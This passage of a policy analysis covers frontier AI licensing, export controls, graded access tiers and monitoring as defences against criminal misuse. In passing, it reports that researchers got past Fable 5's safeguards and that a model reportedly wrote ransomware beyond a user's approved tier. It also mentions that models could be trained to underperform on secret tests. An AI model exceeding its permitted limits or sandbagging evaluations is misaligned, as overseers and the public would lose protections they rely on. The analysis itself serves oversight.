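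Addictive painkillers are a closer match, because some patients lie to get them and others sell what they receive. Prescription control has also failed most badly with these drugs. The American opioid epidemic began largely with pills that doctors had legally prescribed, while manufacturers profited from every extra prescription. An AI company that vets its own customers has a similar conflict of interest.

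### Which features carry over

| Feature of a controlled material | What depends on it | Chips | Weights | Access to a hosted model | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy | Accounting | Yes | No | Yes, while the weights stay secret | No |
| Few suppliers | Supplier groups and export licences | Yes | Only until someone publishes or steals them | Yes, for the strongest models | No |
| Harmful uses look different | Lists of restricted items | No | No | Sometimes, from a user's requests | Sometimes |
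| Visible from outside | Inspections | Large sites only | No | Only to the provider | Only to the provider |
| Agreed dangerous quantity | Thresholds | Only a rough proxy | Only a rough proxy | No | No |
| Owner answers to a government | Treaties and national law | Yes | Not once they are public | Yes | Partly, through the provider |
| Slow to change | Lists that stay current | No, but this makes stockpiling harder | No | No | No |
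| Few legitimate users | Licensing and vetting | Yes, for large clusters | No | Only for specialised abilities | Only on specialised subjects |

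## Licences, export controls and treaties for frontier AI

A government can find the few companies able to train a frontier AI model, set conditions on their work and restrict who buys the chips, but it can't count the copies of a finished model. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a licence to train or release a general-purpose model, though both have some parts of a licensing system.

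### How a licence would work

A licensing system needs a trigger to decide which models it covers. The usual trigger is *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model. A company can estimate this from its plans, so a regulator can act before the model exists. Testing what a model can do is a more direct guide to danger, but developers often discover an ability only after training or even after release, as Belfield points out, and by then someone may have stolen the model.

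A company whose plans cross the trigger has to notify the government. Belfield would tighten this duty in stages as models become more dangerous. At first a company would only announce its training run. Later it would submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators prepare for nuclear power stations. Eventually the duty might become a licensing requirement, and the company would have to wait for approval, as scientists do before certain high-risk biological experiments.

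During training, the company has to protect the weights from thieves, and the regulator has to catch anyone who trains a model in secret. Belfield suggests that large data centres should report how they use their chips. He also describes a proposal for an auditor to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating.

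Before release, independent testers examine the model and its safeguards. The regulator can then approve it, ask for more tests or protections, or refuse. A company that breaks the rules might pay a fine, have to stop a training run, or lose the right to buy new chips, which could hurt a frontier developer more than a fine.

This sequence suits biological weapons fairly well. If testers found that a model gave real help with a dangerous task, the regulator could require better filters before any customer used the model. The sequence does much less to prevent fraud, because a model that writes good business letters will also write good scam letters, and no regulator would refuse a licence for that. Approving a model also doesn't identify the customer who plans to misuse it.

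### Keeping the trigger up to date

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so regulators have to keep lowering a compute threshold if they want it to cover that ability. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest using a broad set of capability tests to decide when to lower it. If reaching a certain score took 10²⁶ calculations last year and takes 4 × 10²⁵ this year, the threshold should fall by 60 per cent. They would add a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They don't want the test results themselves to trigger regulation, since testers can't check for dangers nobody has thought of.

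A falling threshold, however, covers more and more developers. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million today, better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, and the price of computing falls 30 per cent a year. The same ability would cost about $1.3 million after three years and about $70,000 after five. A regulator that kept lowering the threshold to match would license a few giant companies at first, and eventually university departments as well.

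Developers can also improve a finished model without adding much to its total training compute, for example by training it on a stronger model's answers or letting it work longer on each problem. A rule triggered by training compute is therefore most useful for catching an ability when it first appears. It can't stop that ability from spreading for a decade without becoming very intrusive.

### Duties in Europe and the American states

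The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has comparable capabilities or reach, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk. Developers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt developers from these duties. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later.

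A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must examine four risks in particular, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, then report to the Commission's AI Office on why a new model stays within that limit. They must also protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and by outsiders other than states. Meta refused to sign, so it must show its compliance another way. Because the code lets companies write much of their own standard, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model met its limit because the model is safer or because the limit is looser.

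California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, explain how they applied it to each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowing employees. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar as amended, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois legislators also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026.

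| Law or arrangement | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ calculations, or designation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No approval needed, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | No |
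| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | None | No |

China comes closer to licensing. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, although much of the assessment concerns political content.

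The American state laws cover only the worst crimes. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. All the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $893 million, which is less than the law's damage threshold for one incident. Most of the terrorist plots in which someone used a chatbot would also fall below these thresholds. The narrow definition keeps the burden on developers small and focuses their attention on biological weapons and major cyberattacks, where a single failure could be disastrous.

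### Federal testing without a licence

The US government tests frontier models by agreement with the companies. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let its AI centre evaluate models before release.

President Trump extended this approach on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI",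 after the agency that approves medicines, but the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The order's trigger measures only hacking ability, so a model that is very good at biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside it. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. This is the only part of the order aimed directly at criminals, and it creates no new offence.

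In June, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would go further, the Great American AI Act. It would require frontier developers to be open about safety and report incidents, and would set up independent bodies to verify their work. It would also block state rules on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrows the part that overrides state laws.

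Senate negotiators have considered a stronger version that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state laws. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

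### Export controls on chips and weights

American export controls on AI are older and stricter than any federal rules for developers at home. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips to stay within the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers also evade the controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. The policy shifts with trade negotiations too. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

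Chip controls target a rival state's army and industry and affect criminals only indirectly. A fraud gang doesn't train frontier models. It can use a hosted model or run a downloaded one on too few chips to attract attention. But several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so controls that slow those developers also delay when criminals can download a model with a given ability.

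The Biden administration's *AI diffusion* rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups with different access to chips. It also would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, but it exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best published model. The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal that May, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

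The rule would have done little against criminals even if it had been in force. It might have prevented some thefts by discouraging companies from keeping valuable weights in poorly protected data centres abroad. But a licence requirement doesn't stop someone who steals the weights, and the rule didn't restrict open-weight models, which criminals can get without stealing them.

### Rules against knowingly helping a weapons programme

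An older set of export rules applies much more directly to the crimes at issue. Since the early 1990s, *catch-all controls* have required exporters to get a licence for any item, listed or not, if they know it will help someone develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, exporters count as knowing if they are aware of a "high probability" of such use or deliberately avoid finding out. Exporters who notice warning signs must resolve them before going ahead.

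A companion rule covers what American people and companies do, wherever they are and whatever tools they use. An American consultant who used a free foreign model to help a team abroad design a biological weapon would break this rule, even though she exported nothing and anyone could have downloaded the model. The rule bans a purpose, like the general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it doesn't go out of date when the technology changes.

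CSET identifies three gaps in the rules, which don't apply when nobody knows of the harmful purpose, when foreigners abroad use technology outside American jurisdiction, or when everything happens inside the United States with no foreigner involved. Other federal laws against making biological and chemical weapons cover the last case. The knowledge requirement is the harder problem for a company that sells access to a model, because software answers the questions and no employee sees most of them. A company that ignores a conversation about weapons after a filter flags it will find it harder to plead ignorance. That could give a careless company a reason not to monitor conversations, although the rule on deliberate avoidance should weaken the temptation. Catch-all controls also don't cover fraud or one person making a bomb at home.

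The Commerce Department can alert an exporter to a danger it doesn't know about by sending an *is-informed letter*, which requires the company to get a licence for a particular activity. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Lawyers think the department probably used this power for its June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Before that, it had mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

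The order was poorly suited to preventing crime because nationality is very weak evidence of criminal intent, though it may be a reasonable test when a government is worried about a foreign army. The order covered a French nurse and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, but not an American hacker. The hacker lost access only because Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality and shut everyone out.

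The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got help that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that the method had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government published neither its evidence nor the order, so outsiders could not judge which account was right.

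R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is right about models that people have already downloaded, but controls can work on a hosted model, as when Anthropic switched one off worldwide within hours. The more serious problem was the lack of a standard. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set the criteria and the procedure. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases. Amodei called for one days before the letter arrived, although in January he had preferred to begin with transparency.

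### An international agency for AI

Developers can avoid strict national rules by moving to a more lenient country. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI. Belfield has outlined such a body, an International AI Agency that would grow out of the government institutes that already test models. It would begin by running joint evaluations, then agree on standards, and only later monitor compliance and inspect data centres. Like the IAEA, it would promote peaceful uses and check for dangerous ones.

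Belfield proposes a *Secure Chips Agreement*, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to support the agency. A country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier developers. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would check random samples to see whether the chips were where their owners claimed. Chips might later carry features that help auditors verify this remotely. Belfield expects the whole structure to take years or decades to set up.

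Al Ramiah and colleagues want a system that can halt large training runs altogether. They propose chips that limit how much computing a cluster can do or stop working without a valid licence. They concede that many of these hardware features aren't ready.

The bargain depends on chips remaining scarce. A country that can make its own, or is content with older ones, gives up little by staying out. China would be the most important member, but it has the strongest reason to refuse because it is already building its own supply chain to escape American controls. The original treaty has also caused resentment because a few states keep what the others renounce.

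For crime, the larger limitation is that the agency would inspect data centres and governments, not customers. Its inspectors could certify that a company had trained its model openly and tested it well while someone was using that model to plan a bombing. Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to keep weapons materials from non-state actors, would be a closer precedent. An equivalent for AI could require each country to make its providers guard against serious misuse, so that a criminal couldn't switch to a provider in a country without rules. But as with Resolution 1540, some governments would pass the law and never enforce it.

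### The argument of "Superintelligence Strategy"

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give terrorists a more central place in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that rival powers can cooperate against terrorists without trusting each other, because a terrorist with a biological weapon threatens them all. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while preparing to fight each other.

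Their non-proliferation plan covers chips, weights and the models themselves. Governments would track every high-end AI chip much as they track uranium, license each sale and check where the chips end up. Companies would guard weights as closely as states guard weapons designs, and watch for disloyal staff as well as hackers. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, add filters, and limit access to sensitive biological capabilities to people they had vetted.

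Each step of the plan affects criminals more directly than the last. Tracking chips affects who can train a powerful model but barely affects who can use one. Guarding weights prevents theft, but it delays criminals by only months if another developer soon publishes a model that is nearly as good. Refusals, filters and vetting are the measures a would-be attacker encounters, and a company can adopt them without a treaty.

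Another part of "Superintelligence Strategy" may hinder cooperation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to deter one another from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. But a government that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres. Iran has refused inspections for a similar reason since the bombing of its nuclear sites. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that stopping terrorists requires less openness than limiting a rival's AI, since a state can secure its own weights and chips without showing them to anyone. This is fair, but other states would then have to trust that the weights and chips were secure.

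### Power and innovation

An authority with the power to block dangerous models could also use it against models it finds inconvenient. Anthropic's critics in government gave some reason for this worry. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk before the June order, which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Because the government used a private letter and published no criteria, an intent to punish Anthropic could not be ruled out.

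The federal testing framework is open to the same complaint. The White House completed it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers don't know which models it covers or who gets early access. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as quoted in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, because a company that knew them could train its model to do badly on purpose. That doesn't justify hiding the procedure, the list of partners or the grounds for a refusal. Amodei would address the complaint by combining the power to block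 with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

Licensing can also protect large companies from competition, since they can afford lawyers and testers that a start-up can't. Belfield replies that a compute threshold spares small developers, and that the few companies above it make only one or two frontier training runs a year, so the paperwork would be a small part of the cost. California adds a revenue threshold, also to spare small developers. These replies are convincing while dangerous abilities remain expensive to develop, but they get weaker as training becomes cheaper, because the regulator then has to choose between exempting small developers and covering every dangerous model.

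Delay can also weaken security. A month's wait before release could stop criminals from using a new model to find software flaws, but it would also stop most defenders from using it to repair them. A ban on foreign staff could keep out some of the engineers needed to fix a model's safeguards, a risk Rozenshtein raises about controls on model weights. These drawbacks are easier to accept when the threat is biological weapons, because few people need help with the most dangerous work and society can't repair its vulnerability to a new disease as quickly as a company can patch a program.

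Belfield's most ambitious proposal is for the United States and its allies to train frontier models jointly with companies, in a few heavily guarded facilities. This would probably protect the weights better than any licence could, but it would also put the most powerful models in very few hands. Belfield defends it mainly by arguing that control shared by several governments would be more legitimate than control by one government or one large technology company alone.

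## Restricting who can use the strongest capabilities

Under *graded access*, a provider gives stronger or less restricted capabilities only to people it has vetted. This complements a licence, which can settle whether a company may sell a model but not which customers should have it. Graded access works only with hosted models, because nobody can vet the users of a file that anyone can download.

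### How it works

The provider decides which capabilities are too dangerous for general use, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. It blocks requests for them by default, either by training the model to refuse, by running separate filters that check requests and answers, or both. People with a legitimate need can apply for access by proving who they are and explaining their work. If the provider is satisfied, it lifts some of the limits on their accounts, and it can restore those limits at any time.

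Anthropic restricts access to some capabilities by releasing one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable is on general sale. When a Fable user asks about a sensitive subject, a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus series answers instead. Anthropic uses this *fallback* for offensive hacking techniques and for much of virology, toxicology and drug design. Approved users get Mythos, which answers more of these requests itself.

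The weakness of this design is that only the safeguards keep the public from using the restricted abilities. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, the US government issued its June 2026 order after a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic says a new filter blocks their technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

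OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on some ordinary models for approved users, but it also trains separate models for security work, which other people can't use. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them. Removing the filters for approved users raised this only to 2.0 per cent, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 per cent. A criminal who got into a basic approved account would therefore have gained little help with the most dangerous work.

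### Vetting security workers

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more demanding tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, sets out the rules of its rival scheme.

| Tier | Who can apply | Purpose |
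|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, studying malicious software, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | The same for critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work much like Anthropic's lowest tier |
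| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and advanced research on flaws |

An individual who applies to Anthropic must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. The Red Team tier also requires proof of competence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two suitably qualified testers, and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and usually won't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. It reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. Anthropic prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

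OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, pay for a subscription and pass an identity check. Even a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. By September 2026, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI did not say how many applicants it had turned down, so these numbers don't show how strict the programme is.

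The strongest model, GPT-6 Cyber, has the fewest users. OpenAI released it on 5 November 2026 to a select group of Daybreak Red customers who needed separate approval. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working attacks for 948 known flaws in the Linux operating system, compared with 166 for an earlier model.

Users have reported both being refused access despite passing an identity check and getting help beyond what they were approved for. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher complains that OpenAI kept rejecting them after the check succeeded, although Anthropic had approved them immediately. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a blogger whom Anthropic had approved for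 some sensitive work, but not for writing ransomware, reports that Claude wrote it anyway. Each is a single account, but the second is more serious, because if the model doesn't follow an access tier's limits, the tier offers little protection against a member who turns out to be dishonest.

### Vetting biologists

The biology programmes are narrower and mostly admit institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to show that its research fits its mission, name someone to watch for insider threats, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects that anyone has misused its access. OpenAI's specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has its own application process. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions can get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still refuse to help with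 weapons.

Anthropic set up a programme for life scientists with the US government and has only just enrolled its first participants. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes the programme as invitation-only. Anthropic says in *Expanding support for scientists* that biologists and chemists outside the programme must keep using its Opus models for now.

Requiring users to belong to an institution makes sense in biology. Few people outside laboratories need the most sensitive help, and a laboratory can supervise its staff in ways that a software company can't. The requirement works less well in computer security, because much of the world's software depends on volunteers who have no employer to vouch for them.

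### What sets off the safeguards, and what they cost

AI companies set danger thresholds for their models, and their policies require stronger safeguards for models that reach them. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its model Astra because the model had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It later released Astra with standard safeguards for ordinary users and relaxed ones for Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI also rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, one level above its predecessor.

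A company can also choose to restrict a model before it reaches a threshold, so the thresholds set only a minimum level of protection. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its next threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but still withheld the model's research biology capabilities from general users.

That caution also interrupts legitimate users. Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions on average, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The great majority of these fallbacks were probably unjustified, because serious criminals are so rare. Suppose one session in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, and a filter catches nine in ten of these while interrupting 1 per cent of all other sessions. In a million sessions, it would stop nine serious attempts and interrupt about 10,000 other sessions.

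Most of the 10,000 would lose little, since a fallback gives them a weaker model's answer instead of none. But some users would be interrupted much more than others, so a virologist may see interruptions all day while a novelist may never see one. Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology at all, and OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

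The filters have become less intrusive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent, mainly on everyday questions about health and education. With Fable 5.1, programmers using Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the hacking safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that let everyone use the model to find software flaws, though not to exploit them. Both figures are relative, so they don't show how many interruptions remain.

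Graded access makes broad filters easier to justify, because a specialist they block can apply for an exemption. The exemption helps only if the application is quick and the people who need it most can qualify.

### Comparison with laboratories and banks

Governments vet the staff of laboratories that hold dangerous germs, and banks vet their customers to prevent money laundering. AI companies are adopting parts of both practices.

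| Step | US laboratory staff | Bank customers | Users of restricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The government | The bank, under legal rules | The AI company, mostly under its own rules |
| Identity | Personal details and fingerprints | Identity documents, and the owners behind a company | Identity documents or company registration |
| Background | Criminal, immigration and other records | Sanctions lists, with closer checks on risky customers | For higher tiers, the employer's word that it has checked its staff |
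| Purpose | Work in a registered laboratory | Expected use of the account | A description of the work, sometimes with evidence |
| After approval | Inspections and periodic rechecks | Monitoring of transactions | Monitoring of requests |
| After a refusal | A formal appeal | Another bank | A new application, or another provider |

The biggest difference is that the FBI can search criminal records, while an AI company can use a passport and a selfie only to confirm an applicant's identity. The company can partly make up for this by watching what people do with their access.

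Access checks for the entry-level AI tiers are more like those at banks, which also have to vet many strangers quickly. Criminals still get bank accounts through front companies or by paying other people to open them, so the checks make crime more expensive without preventing it. Banks also sometimes drop whole groups of customers, such as charities working in war zones, because vetting them costs more than their accounts earn. An AI company could easily turn away small foreign applicants for the same reason.

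Vetting for the top AI tiers is closer to laboratory vetting, since 25 named people are few enough to examine individually. A government records check on each person would be reasonable, and Anthropic's joint reviews with the US government are a step toward that.

Regulators have fined banks billions of dollars for careless checks on customers, while an AI company that approves the wrong person mainly risks its reputation.

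### Thieves and impostors

A criminal who can't pass the checks may steal access from someone who has passed them. Anthropic reports that in one of the 2026 hacking cases, attackers stole a company's *API key*, a code that lets a program use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Both companies have made such thefts harder. OpenAI says it requires individual Daybreak members to sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing the keys on 15 December 2026. A thief who stole a seven-day key at a random moment could use it for three and a half days on average. These measures don't stop an intruder who takes over a signed-in employee's computer.

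Criminals can also apply under false names, or under their own with a false purpose. OpenAI says in *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form, that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. The checks can still be worthwhile. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants are criminals, and the checks reject 90 per cent of them along with 5 per cent of honest applicants. Two criminals would get in instead of 20, but the company would turn away about 500 honest people. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the two could do. It may be acceptable for a tool that analyses malicious software, but much less so for one that could help design a biological virus.

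### Who gets left out

Large companies qualify most easily. The early members of OpenAI's programme included Bank of America, BlackRock and Citi, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that these firms rely on open-source software, whose maintainers have no corporate defence budgets and will face attackers with automated tools.

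AI companies have tried to address this complaint with subsidies and entry-level access tiers. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access for groups such as water utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers, and aims for it to be used within six months. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Individual maintainers can also apply for both companies' entry-level tiers. But OpenAI's entry-level tier doesn't reduce refusals on its newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Daybreak Red does that, and individuals can't apply for it.

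Another remedy is to share a model's results without sharing the model. Anthropic's code-scanning product runs Mythos in the background and gives the customer a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos for anything else, so a dishonest one has far less to misuse. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar arrangement, in which partners use OpenAI's security models on behalf of clients who never get direct access. This suits a small hospital that wants its software repaired, but not a researcher who needs to explore an unfamiliar problem. A criminal could also learn from a list of flaws, so the provider has to check that customers own the code they scan.

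Poorer countries tend to wait longer for access. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and OpenAI's subsidies began in the United States and are due to reach partner countries later. Some of the benefit still reaches poorer countries, because a clinic in Kenya can install the same software repairs as one in Ohio. OpenAI's free programme for defensive biology accepts qualified applicants from anywhere, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*.

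Access could also become part of an international bargain. In CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, the security scholar Paul Scharre suggested that countries that accept controls on AI should get easier access to powerful models for peaceful work, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with nuclear energy. Access is a stronger incentive now that companies hold some abilities back than it was when they sold their best models to almost anyone.

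### Who decides, and how quickly

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's terms for biologists let it suspend users without a refund. The companies also profit from the customers they approve, some of whom may compete with them.

Members have little power in their relationship with OpenAI. In late October 2026, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that some members feared their work would train a competitor. OpenAI then said that they could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only for safety.

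The case for letting companies decide is that they know their models best and can change the rules within days. They also offer some recourse. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after a week, and in a letter to one applicant, Anthropic (2026) pointed to a form for challenging wrongful blocks. But the company reviews complaints about its own decisions. A law could leave the decisions with companies while requiring published criteria, written reasons and an outside appeal, as the rules for laboratory staff already do in part. Letting a government decide would bring more public accountability but also risk political favouritism.

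Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Slow decisions on access can hurt them too. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but says high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer. Even two days is too long for a company under attack, since intruders can take over its systems within hours. Organisations therefore need to apply before they have an emergency.

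Restriction can give defenders a head start that a general release would not. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, so that they could repair flaws before criminals had a comparable model. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then fixed. Other defenders can still use ordinary models for routine work such as reviewing code and fixing known problems, so restriction disadvantages only those who need the advanced tools but can't get approval.

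### Which criminals it stops

Graded access does almost nothing to stop fraud or most of the terrorist plots in which someone has used a chatbot. A scammer needs fluent text and patience, which every ordinary model can supply. A model may refuse to help a would-be bomber, but he doesn't need any ability that companies reserve for vetted users.

Anthropic's September 2026 report shows that criminals can steal data from hundreds of organisations without the strongest models. The operations it describes used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse involving Fable or Mythos was a case of *distillation*, in which someone trains another model on a stronger one's answers. This may mean that the restrictions worked, but the evidence is weak because the first Mythos model came out only part-way through the period the report covers.

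The restrictions matter more for finding unknown flaws and turning them into attacks in large numbers. An ordinary criminal gang would struggle to pass Anthropic's Red Team checks, so it would have to steal access or wait until someone publishes a comparable model. The wait might last only months, because open-weight models follow the leading models closely.

In biology, graded access is most effective against novices and lone attackers, who have no institution to vouch for them and no plausible reason to need advanced virology. States can get around it by applying through real research institutes or using their own models. It also offers little protection against a qualified scientist with a respectable job who is secretly planning an attack. He could pass every check while lying only about his intentions, and after approval he could be detected only through his behaviour.

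## Monitoring use and reporting suspicious users

Because vetting can't reveal intentions, providers also monitor what people do with their models. Anyone can use an ordinary chatbot, so monitoring is almost the only way its provider can discover that a customer is dangerous.

### From an automated flag to the police

No company could employ enough people to read every conversation, so software does the first check. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several tools, including classifiers, which sort text into categories; AI models that reason about what a user is doing; and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI's posts on violence don't give figures for how many conversations this software flags or how often it is wrong.

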